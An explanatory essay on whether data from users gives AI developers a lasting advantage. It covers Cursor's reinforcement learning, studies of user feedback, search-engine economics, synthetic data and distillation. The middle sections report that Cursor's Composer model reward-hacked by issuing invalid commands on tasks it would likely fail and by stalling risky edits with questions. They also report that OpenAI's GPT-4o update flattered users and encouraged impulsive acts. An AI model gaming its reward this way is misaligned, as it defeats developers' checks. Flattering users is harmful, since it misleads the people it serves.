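
so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The method requires data from the model as it currently stands, so Cursor releases an updated version to users, collects their reactions, and trains again. In September 2025 each round took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If programmers made the same number of requests, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain came from learning when not to make a suggestion. That is useful because wrong suggestions interrupt people, but it is different from learning to write better code.

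Acceptance has other faults as a score. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system that records a rejection if the programmer has not pressed Tab within ten seconds, although the programmer may still be reading. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, and it now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

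In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can train and release a new version about every five hours, using billions of tokens of user interactions each time. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Those gains are small for so much data, and the researchers write that the signal is so noisy that they need very large batches. The new version also responded 10.3 percent faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

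Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the scoring during training, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, since it could not lose points that way. Later it began putting off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor's staff noticed both problems and corrected the reward.

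### Do complaints in conversation help?

A chat user has less reason than a programmer to finish the job properly, so the evidence from ordinary conversation is more mixed. Jin and colleagues at Meta trained a model on users' complaints. When a WildChat user objected to an answer, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrote the answer to take the objection into account. Training then made the rewritten answer more likely and the original less likely. They had OpenAI's o3 compare the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones on later conversations from 100 users.

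The untrained model won 32.5 percent of these comparisons and the trained one 52.0 percent. A control model, trained on answers it had rewritten without seeing the objections, won 46.3 percent. So about 14 points of the 19.5-point gain came from practice on users' requests, and only about 6 depended on what users said was wrong. Filtering mattered far more, since the improvement shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5 when the team left out the step that discards poor examples.

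Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. This is some evidence that a platform's reach is valuable, though any large app has far more than 1,268 users.

The most direct evidence against learning from complaints comes from Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had disliked, once with the user's complaint in view and once without. They then trained smaller models on 20,000 conversations of each kind. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 out of 10 on a set of short questions when the rewrites had drawn on the complaints and 6.38 when they had not. On a harder set of real requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them. It had scored 26.0 before this training, so learning from the complaints made it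 worse at those requests.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may weaken its habit of following clear instructions. They also found that praise is a poor guide, because prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average and some users praised the model for ignoring its safety rules. Feedback is also hard to find. In fully labeled conversations, their automatic detector caught only 36 percent of the messages that human readers had marked as feedback.

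Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers measure the benefit. They took good answers to 500 difficult prompts and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them, such as by swapping cause and effect. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair the answers with and without a user's comment on the problem. The comment raised the repair rate from 86.3 to 95.6 percent for the larger model and from 42.7 to 77.9 percent for the smaller one. On 1,000 real examples, the rate rose from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one.

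They then asked a stronger model which repair was better, as earlier researchers had done. They looked only at real cases where the repair made with the comment had fixed the problem and the one made without it had not. The judge chose the successful repair 34 percent of the time for the larger model's answers and 54 percent for the smaller model's. If AI judges often miss the improvements that feedback brings, experiments that rely on them will understate its value. This could apply to Liu and colleagues' results, since a model graded both of their tests.

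The experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues shows that user complaints contain useful information, but not that a developer can build that information into a model that works better for everyone. They revised individual answers and did not retrain a model. They also counted a problem as solved if the new answer addressed the user's comment, which favors answers written with the comment in view. On the real examples, their automatic check agreed only weakly with human readers.

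### The update that flattered people

Training on user ratings can also improve every metric a company tracks while the product gets worse. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

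OpenAI had scored the model's training answers on several things, such as correctness, safety and whether people liked them. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, so OpenAI did not blame the ratings alone.

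OpenAI released the update after automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training.

Nie and colleagues found a similar bias at Meta. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learned to score flattery higher. This was one reason Meta did not use such predictions in its reinforcement learning.

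### How much people type, and how much of it is useful

In mid-2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent it about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That was still OpenAI's latest official daily count in 2026, according to *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a running list kept by the marketing software vendor Superlines.

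Jin and colleagues give average lengths for two kinds of message in WildChat, 725 characters for opening requests and 272 for follow-ups with feedback. If new and repeated requests are as long as opening ones, and praise is as long as other feedback, the average message has about 600 characters. That is roughly 150 tokens, at four characters per token. A year's messages then come to

2.5 billion × 365 × 150 ≈ 137 trillion tokens

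ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users by the middle of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). If each sent as many messages as in 2025, the total would be about 195 trillion tokens. If every message were as short as the average follow-up, the 2025 traffic would come to only 62 trillion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who stay with ChatGPT send 50 percent more messages a day after six months.

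In a year, then, one chatbot's users may enter between a fifth and two-thirds as much text as the 300 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for all usable public writing. But unlike Epoch AI's estimate, these figures are not adjusted for quality. Much of what people enter is questions, which contain little knowledge that a model lacks, and the answers come from the model itself. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes mostly everyday tasks, such as looking for information and practical guidance, and millions of people will ask for much the same thing.

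Much feedback also applies only to the person who gave it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a developer should not teach the model that every pasta recipe should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model check real feedback, and it judged that only 47.9 percent should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest could still help a company adapt its answers to each user.

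Privacy protections further limit what a model can learn from its users. A model can reproduce parts of its training text, so a company that trains on private conversations risks showing one person's details to another. Meta and Tencent both delete identifying information before training, and Dong and colleagues write that a company must also protect secrets in its customers' code. Such filters tend to discard the specific details that make professional work informative.

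Consent also limits what a company can use. OpenAI has long let people on individual plans opt out of training, and outsiders don't know how many do. OpenAI and its main competitors by default exclude what business customers enter. Companies buy business plans partly for this protection, because their staff work with contracts, source code and patient records. The conversations that remain are largely personal. In mid-2025, more than 70 percent of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. A developer that wants to train on expert work therefore gets less of it from a popular chatbot than the number of users suggests, and may have to pay experts instead.

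### Which skills gain most

User data helps most with small decisions that people make many times a day and correct immediately. Autocomplete is the clearest case, though much of the benefit there comes from choosing the right length and timing for suggestions. Logs also expose faults that a company's own tests miss. For example, Meta's AI characters often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. Nie and colleagues collected such replies from live traffic, trained on corrected versions, and cut the failure rate on a difficult test set from 75 to 1.5 percent. User data should also help with tone, format and personal taste, since only users can say what they prefer, but the GPT-4o update showed the risk of taking their ratings at face value.

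Models learn much less from their users in mathematics, science and difficult programming. Jin and colleagues raised a model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent by training it on comments about its mistakes, but the users were simulated, and their comments came from an existing set of solutions that human annotators had marked step by step. Meta's seventh character model scored 50.5 percent on a standard mathematics test, against 68.0 percent for the Llama model it started from. That version came before the public launch, so tuning for engaging conversation caused the drop, not the public's data.

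Jackson and colleagues explain that, in programming, simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. A company can therefore create its own practice tasks and check the answers by running the code. Cursor has done so on a large scale, despite having one of the best collections of programmers' reactions. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that the company trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, a program removes a feature from working software and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

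As a model improves, it also has less to learn from users about plain errors. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted mistakes, a user's comment raised the small model's repair rate by 35 points but the large model's by only 9, because the large model already found most of the mistakes on its own.

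## Does a lead in user data last?

Autocomplete tools at Tencent and Cursor improved by learning from programmers, but an improvement gives a company a lasting lead only if its competitors can't match it. People who believe in data moats usually explain why they can't by pointing to the data flywheel. The loop keeps turning only if four things are true:

1. More users give the company more data that it can learn from.
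2. The data makes the product better.
3. People notice the improvement and choose the product because of it.
4. Rivals can't get similar data or make the same improvement without it.

Tencent used only a tiny share of the requests it already had, so doubling its users would have added little useful data. OpenAI had plenty of thumbs-up ratings, but training on them helped make ChatGPT worse.

Even when all four conditions hold, the loop may be weak. Suppose the data from 100 new users improves a product enough to attract another 50. Those 50 attract 25, and so on, and the total levels off near 200. If the data from 100 users attracts only one more person, the total stops at about 101. Growth continues without limit only if every 100 new users attract at least 100 more.

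### When a smaller rival wins

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright analyze how learning from customer data affects competition. They distinguish two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, one person's data improves the product for everyone, as when Google Maps uses drivers' movements to predict traffic. In within-user learning, a person's data improves the product only for that person, as when a Nest thermostat learns what temperature its owner likes.

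Their model has two companies, an incumbent I and an entrant E, which compete on price in every period. A company's product is worth s + f(N) to a customer. The s is what the product would be worth without any learning, and f(N) is the value added by learning from N periods of sales. The function f rises until the company has nothing more to learn. The entrant wins if s_E − s_I is at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

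where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the next period matters compared with this one. Δ is therefore the incumbent's average advantage from data over all future periods, with nearer periods counting for more.

Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can, which adds $10 to the value of its product. The entrant starts from nothing and gains $1 of value for each period in which it wins the customers, but its better methods let it eventually reach $12. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, Δ is about $3.50, which is how much better the entrant's product must be in other ways. If δ is 0.98, Δ is about −$0.55, so the entrant wins even if the products are otherwise equal. It sells below cost at first because it expects to earn the money back. If the entrant could only ever reach $10, Δ would be about $1 when δ is 0.98, and the incumbent would keep a modest advantage.

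In this model, whoever wins one period goes on to win all the later ones, as believers in the flywheel expect. But an entrant that starts with less data can still win if it has a steeper or longer learning curve, somebody will finance its early losses, and it has room to cut its price. If both products must be free, customers who lose nothing by switching later compare the products as they are today. The incumbent then wins with its $10 advantage, and the entrant never collects any data. This exception is important because web search and many chatbots are free.

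Hagiu and Wright conclude that the belief in an unbeatable edge from customer data "is usually wrong," according to Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*.

### Common questions and rare ones

Diminishing returns are the main reason a smaller rival can catch up. Suppose a search engine that has seen a question n times gives a bad answer with probability 1/√n. A large engine has ten times as many users as a small one, so it has seen every question ten times as often.

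| Question | Times the large engine has seen it | Times the small engine has seen it | Bad answers, large engine | Bad answers, small engine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 points |
| Rare | 100 | 10 | 10% | 32% | 22 points |

Nobody would notice the quality gap on the common question. If both engines collect a hundred times as much data, the large engine still has ten times as much as the small one, but the gap on the rare question falls from 22 points to about 2.

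Whether a data lead lasts depends heavily on how much of a product's use consists of unusual cases. In search, the gap lasts if people keep asking new rare questions. When rare questions make up three-quarters of searches, the small engine's answers are bad about 16 percentage points more often overall than the large engine's. When they make up a tenth, the difference is only about 2.4 points.

### Measurements from search engines

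Search is the best place to test whether a lead in user data lasts because search engines have learned from clicks for decades. The cleanest test kept a search engine's program fixed and changed only its data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues ran it in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, and reported it in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025). They drew 5,000 searches from five groups, from the most popular to the rarest. Cliqz produced results for each search with its full record of past clicks and with smaller amounts, down to a thousandth of the record. Research assistants and 563 online workers rated the results for 493 of the searches without knowing where the results came from.

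For popular searches, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare searches, its results were much worse but were still improving when it used all of its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare searches than for popular ones. The rare searches in the experiment came up about once a week each, but together they made up 74 percent of the traffic. Klein and colleagues could not tell whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data. Cliqz closed shortly after the experiment.

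Patrick Bajari and colleagues reported a similar flattening at Amazon in 2019. The company's forecasts of a product's weekly sales became more accurate as the product's sales history grew, but each extra week helped less. Adding data on more products hardly helped. A retailer that sells a million products therefore has little advantage in forecasting sales of any one of them over a retailer that has sold the same item for just as long.

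Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found even less benefit from old data. They studied cases where search engines changed how long they stored past searches, and found little evidence that shorter storage made results less accurate. According to The Sociable's *Data retention fails to improve search results* (2017), the changes were Yahoo's in 2008 and 2011 and Bing's in 2010. The study left out Google, which had not changed its policy. It also tests the value of old data more than the value of scale, because an engine that deletes old logs still receives millions of new searches every day. Meta's character chatbots likewise learned much more from recent conversations than from old ones.

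Two other studies found larger benefits. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) used Yahoo's records and found that longer histories of individual users help a search engine learn faster from everyone's searches. A company that knows a lot about each person may therefore gain more from every additional user, an effect that studies would miss if they only counted searches. Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) worked with a smaller search engine in China that used the market leader's autocomplete service to help generate its suggestions. In a 108-day experiment with 2.3 million randomly assigned users, they cut off that service for some of them. Klein and colleagues report that clicks on search suggestions fell by 4.6 percent.

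The largest recent estimate of the returns to data comes from Bing. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) followed 43,991 search terms that Bing had not seen in the previous year and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. People who search for a news event early may click more than those who search later, regardless of the results, so the researchers counted only changes in clicking that came from a change in the top result.

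They found that each doubling of searches adds a roughly constant amount to the click rate on the top result. Going from 1 search to 5,000 raises it by 6.1 percentage points, while Schäfer and Sapi found a rise of 3 to 5 points over the same range in Yahoo data. If Bing had all of Google's data, its click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, or about one extra click in every 77 searches.

This curve is worse for small rivals than the square-root example above. If each doubling of data adds the same amount to click rate, an engine with ten times the data keeps the same small lead however large both engines become. The smaller engine can narrow the gap only if its data grows by a larger percentage than the leader's.

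Klein and colleagues think more data would help small engines considerably, while Allcott and colleagues think it would do little for Bing. Both could be right, because Cliqz was tiny and Bing already sees enough searches to be well into diminishing returns. But Allcott and colleagues had to extrapolate from new search terms to very popular ones, and they call this part of their work speculative.

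### Do people notice better results?

The third condition, that people choose a product because it has improved, may be the least likely to hold in search. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 American desktop users and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Before the experiment, 96 percent of them used Google for most searches.

The researchers required one group to choose a default search engine and helped them change it. Only 1.2 percent of Google users moved to Bing. They offered another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. Of the people offered $10, 58 percent switched, and a third of those kept Bing when the payments ended and they had to choose again. Two-thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected.

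The extension reversed the order of the search results for some of the people on Bing. People rated the results as worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. This suggests that a small gain in quality from extra data would attract few users. Quality could still matter, because the data is consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate several policies in a market with only Google and Bing.

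| Simulated change | Google's share | Benefit to users, dollars per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | 0 |
| Google gives Bing its search and click data | 88.9% | 0.01 |
| Chrome asks new users to choose an engine | 87.6% | 0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | −72.91 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | 0.06 |
| Users pay attention, know both engines' quality and can switch freely | 75.7% | 5.92 |

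The simulations also show a weak flywheel. When a policy moved users to Bing, better results from the extra data increased the shift by only about 1 percent, or about one more user for every 100 who moved.

Google's advantage therefore seems to come largely from being the engine that people have already tried. For companies with AI products, platform reach could be very valuable even if the data it brings is not. These findings call for caution because the participants were paid survey takers, who may care more about $10 than most people do, and the experiment left out phones. Microsoft also supplied the Bing data, three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

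### The fight over Google's search data

Courts and regulators have had to decide whether Google's data lead is a problem while economists still disagree. The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, especially by paying Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine. Google was spending about $26 billion a year on these deals.

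Judge Amit Mehta decided the remedy in September 2025. He refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He let Google keep paying for default placement but banned exclusive deals, for both its search engine and its Gemini chatbot. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results, but not its advertising data. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department filed a cross-appeal in February.

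The European Union's Digital Markets Act, in force for the largest platforms since March 2024, lets other search engines request data on what Google's users search for. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify which data Google must share under this rule, how it should anonymize the data, and whether companies that run AI chatbots qualify for access.

Anonymization could determine how much user data is worth to rivals. An unusual search can reveal who typed it, so a strict privacy filter tends to remove rare searches first. Klein and colleagues found that a small search engine learns most from rare searches, so a collection filtered down to popular ones would give rivals data they hardly need.

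Klein and colleagues support the European rule as necessary but probably not sufficient. They draw on a theory by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller in which user data makes each improvement cheaper. A leader can then copy a challenger's improvement at a lower cost, and investors who foresee this do not fund the challenger. Both companies end up with less reason to innovate. Sharing data would remove the leader's cost advantage, and the leader would lose little because it could still use the data itself. Google is a counterexample to any simple version of this theory, since it overtook Yahoo, the leading search engine of the 1990s.

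In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to win customers with low prices now. If the entrant would otherwise have competed hard, data sharing can therefore leave customers worse off, at least until the data arrives. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that market power lies increasingly in controlling how future data is generated and who has access to it. On that view, sharing past records does not remove the source of the advantage.

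### Moats for AI products

Knowledge at Wharton reports that Kartik Hosanagar, a Wharton professor, advises investors to judge AI companies by how well their products learn from use. He considers current performance easy to copy. Jasper, which sold AI writing tools, reached a valuation of $1.5 billion in late 2022. ChatGPT then undercut its business almost overnight, because Jasper relied on a model that competitors could also use.

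Unusual data did not give Bloomberg a lasting lead either. The financial data company trained its model BloombergGPT partly on its own large archive. The model beat GPT-3 on financial tasks when it came out, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 surpassed it within a year. The archive was not behavioral data, so the case is weak evidence about learning from users. It is good evidence on the fourth condition, though, because general models became better at finance without the archive.

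Hosanagar concludes that a fixed collection of data is not enough and that the lasting advantage is a product that learns continuously from what people do with it. But he also argues that the most powerful feedback loops don't need people, because a program checks the model's work. This weakens the case for a lasting lead from user data, since a competitor with few users and enough compute can run the same loop. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* also argues that fears of data leading to monopoly in generative AI are overstated, and warns that acting on them early could harm competition.

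Rivals can also train on the answers of a leader's model, a method called distillation, so they can gain improvements that came from the leader's private data. A company's knowledge of a particular customer is harder to copy.

Businesses that build on someone else's model acquire a similar kind of knowledge. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, current version November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues study a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users. Cursor, for example, combines models from several developers with its own tools and instructions. The company learns the model's strengths and faults as its product is used, which makes it cheaper to adapt the next model from the same developer. In this theory, the flywheel is the company's know-how, and the underlying model does not improve.

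The developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness, meaning how much information, tooling and freedom to modify the model it offers. Openness attracts business now, but much of what the developer publishes also makes it easier to move to a rival that arrives later. Xu and colleagues find three strategies:

- **Harvest.** If customers learn little that is specific to the model, the developer is fully open, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave when the rival arrives.
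- **Defend.** If they learn more, the developer keeps the fee high but restricts openness to make leaving expensive.
- **Dominate.** If they learn a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and is fairly open again, because the customer's experience is enough to keep it from leaving.

A law that required full openness could therefore backfire. A developer that would have chosen Dominate could no longer hold on to its customer, so it would raise its fee to earn more while it still had the customer. The customer might then invest less in adapting the model, despite having better access to it. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap. It can disappear when a company can apply its experience with one developer's model to another's. The theory doesn't measure how much experience carries over, but Cursor's use of several developers' models at once suggests that a fair amount does, at least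 among programming tools.

*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) calls an assistant's memory of past conversations the strongest form of lock-in so far. An assistant that knows someone's goals and habits needs shorter instructions, and the person loses that convenience by switching to another. Brcic argues that the value of this memory grows faster than the amount the assistant remembers.

In the model in Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning*, memory is within-user learning, which makes it harder for each person to switch without making the product better for anyone else. A company with ten million devoted users would have as strong a hold on each of them as a company with a billion. Customers who foresee being locked in will also demand a better deal at the start, which reduces the company's profit. Memory creates a network effect only when it combines with learning across users. People then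 want to choose the assistant they expect others to choose, because it will improve fastest and be hard to leave later. Even so, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network.

Users could also move an assistant's memory to a competitor if they were able to export it. Brcic wants laws that would require companies to let users export everything an assistant remembers, much as European privacy law already lets people transfer their personal data. Brcic argues that memory locks users in but doesn't measure the effect. To test it, researchers could compare how long people stay with an assistant with its memory on and with it off, or time how long a new assistant takes to become as useful as the old one.

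## What can replace data from real users?

A developer with few users can have a model write its training data, pay experts to write it, or train on the answers of a rival's stronger model. Generating data with a model mostly requires chips, while hiring experts mostly requires money. Collecting a rival's answers requires little of either, but the rival usually forbids training on them and can try to block access.

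### When models learn from models

The usual objection to synthetic data is that a model trained on another model's output inherits its mistakes and omissions. Suppose one document in a collection of 100 mentions a rare bird. A model trained on the collection will mention the bird in about one of every hundred documents it writes. If it writes 100 documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none mentions the bird (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). In that case, a second model trained only on those documents can't learn about the bird, and neither can any later one. Common subjects take longer to disappear, so each generation tends to cover a narrower range than the one before.

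Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they call model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate replacements for the articles, trained the next model on the replacements, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors. The damage was minor when every generation was also trained on a tenth of the original articles.

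Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their real text. They kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. A calculation with people's heights shows how much this changes. Suppose a program estimates a population's average height from 100 measurements, and individual heights typically differ from the average by 10 centimeters. The estimate will typically be off by 10/√100, or 1 centimeter. The program then generates 100 heights around its estimate, and its successor learns only from those. The successor inherits the first error and adds a new one of the same size. After n generations, the expected squared error is

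1 + 1 + 1 + … = n

so after 100 generations the estimate is typically off by 10 centimeters. If each successor instead learns from all the data so far, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total and contributes only 1/n of its error. The expected squared error is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical error stays below 1.3 centimeters, however many generations follow.

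Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for linear regression. In their experiments with small language models, image generators and a model of molecules, quality fell steadily when they replaced real data with synthetic data and stayed roughly level when they added synthetic data to the real data.

Accumulation doesn't remove every worry. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) analyzes a simple model in which a fixed share of the data is synthetic and flawed. Even a share of 1 percent can keep additional data from improving the result, because the amount of flawed data grows with the total. Neither theory accounts for checking synthetic data before using it, which laboratories spend much of their effort on.

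### Rewriting the web

Developers can also have a model rewrite a web page instead of inventing a document. The facts still come from people, and the model changes only the wording. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, using more than 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. They prepared 23 versions of a web collection. In nine, a model had rewritten some or all of the pages as clearer prose, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to the results for each version.

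Mixtures of rewritten and natural text gave a lower loss than either kind alone, and the best mixture changed with scale. The table gives the losses calculated from the fitted constants for question-and-answer rewriting, assuming the developer chooses the best model size for each amount of compute.

| Share of text rewritten | Loss at 10²² operations | Loss at 10²⁴ operations | Loss at 10²⁶ operations |
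|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.96 | 2.11 | 1.73 |
| One-third | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.61 |
| Two-thirds | 2.39 | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| All | 2.53 | 1.91 | 1.64 |

Their largest runs used about 10²² operations, so the other two columns extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Differences of a few hundredths could also come from rounding in the published constants. The advantage over purely natural text is much larger. At 10²² operations, a model trained only on natural text would need about six times as much compute to match one trained on the mixture that is one-third rewritten.

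Many of the same researchers reached a similar figure in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for which they trained more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of text, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than natural text alone, and the best share of rewritten text settled at about 30 percent. The two studies agree less about entirely rewritten text. The earlier one found no speedup, while the constants behind the table imply a fairly large one. Both studies measure how well a model predicts text, so neither shows how much better it would answer questions or write code.

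Rewriting text takes little computation compared with a large training run. The 2025 study found that using models with more than about 8 billion parameters for rewriting did not reliably produce better training data. A model of that size uses about 16 billion operations to read a token and another 16 billion to write one. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Rewriting a third of that text would add about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, or less than half a percent. The share of chip time would be higher, because chips work less efficiently when they write one token after another, but still small.

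Rewriting public text lets developers get more out of a limited supply, but it can't add facts that nobody has published.

### When a program can check the answer

Reinforcement learning turns chips into new training data more directly if a program can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics and code. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success, a correct solution takes 100 attempts on average, or a million tokens at 10,000 tokens per attempt. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists a price of $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. At that price the solution costs $15, though a developer running its own model would pay less. If the chance of success is one in a million, a solution costs $150,000. Developers therefore look for problems that their current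 model solves occasionally, and move on to harder ones as it improves.

Collapse is less of a danger here because the checker adds information that the model doesn't have. A faulty program can fail its tests no matter how plausible it looks. The solutions can still become too similar, for instance if the model finds one method that works and stops trying others.

The problems themselves can also come from a program, as Cursor's synthetic programming tasks do.

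This doesn't work for taste, because no program can determine whether a joke is funny or a letter of condolence is tactful. A developer can have a second model grade the attempts against written criteria, but the grader's standards still come from people's writing and ratings. The model being trained will also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, which is how Meta's twelfth character model failed.

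Private business practice is also difficult because some of it is unwritten. An insurer may have an unwritten rule about which late claims to accept, and a model can't work it out through repeated attempts. Once someone at the insurer writes the rule down, a program can check whether the model follows it. The main reason to pay experts is to get this kind of knowledge written down.

### Experts and practice environments

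A practice environment is a simulated workplace in which a model can act and a program or grader can score the result. One might contain a copy of an online shop's software and a request to refund an order. A program then checks in the shop's database whether the right customer got the right amount. Engineers build the software, and people who know the work write the tasks, example solutions and grading criteria.

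The leading laboratories spend a lot on substitutes for user data, though much less than they spend on compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion that year on data, including experts and environments, and about $8 billion in 2030. It also reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. This suggests that OpenAI's data in 2025 cost at most about a fifth as much as its research compute, and probably less, because its compute bill was rising quickly. The data figures were plans, and spending on AI has grown steeply since.

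The compute bill grows faster because each new model has to attempt the tasks again. Suppose an expert spends five hours creating a task and its test at $100 an hour, so the task costs $500. A laboratory then has its model attempt the task 1,000 times, using 50,000 tokens each time. Those 50 million tokens cost $750 at Kimi K3's price. The laboratory can reuse the task for free when it trains its next model, but it must pay for another 1,000 attempts.

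Experts can supply professional work that ordinary chatbot users rarely type in, such as a tax return with an unusual problem. They can also explain why an answer is wrong, whereas a user may just leave. They are less good at showing what people will want next month. Meta's annotators, for example, still needed fresh conversations from the public to judge.

Environments have their own faults. A model can learn the wrong behavior by satisfying a careless test, as Cursor found with Composer. A copy of a shop's software also leaves out much of what makes the real job hard, such as customers who give the wrong order number.

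Expert data can replace much of what a company learns from users at work, but it is unlikely to give the buyer a lasting lead. Any laboratory with enough money can buy it, and the firms that recruit experts generally work for several laboratories at once.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. A developer can also use the teacher to write practice tasks or to grade the student's attempts. AI labs routinely distill their own models into smaller versions that are cheaper to run.

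Distillation appeals to developers with few chips because they can reuse each answer from another model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes an unnamed former Alibaba engineer making this point. It also describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would depend on other people's breakthroughs.

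Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competitors. Open-weight models usually come with looser terms, and American companies use them too. For example, Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026).

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, gives a reason why copying answers works poorly on long tasks. Suppose the student departs from what the teacher would have done with probability ε at each step. The chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is

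1 − (1 − ε)^T

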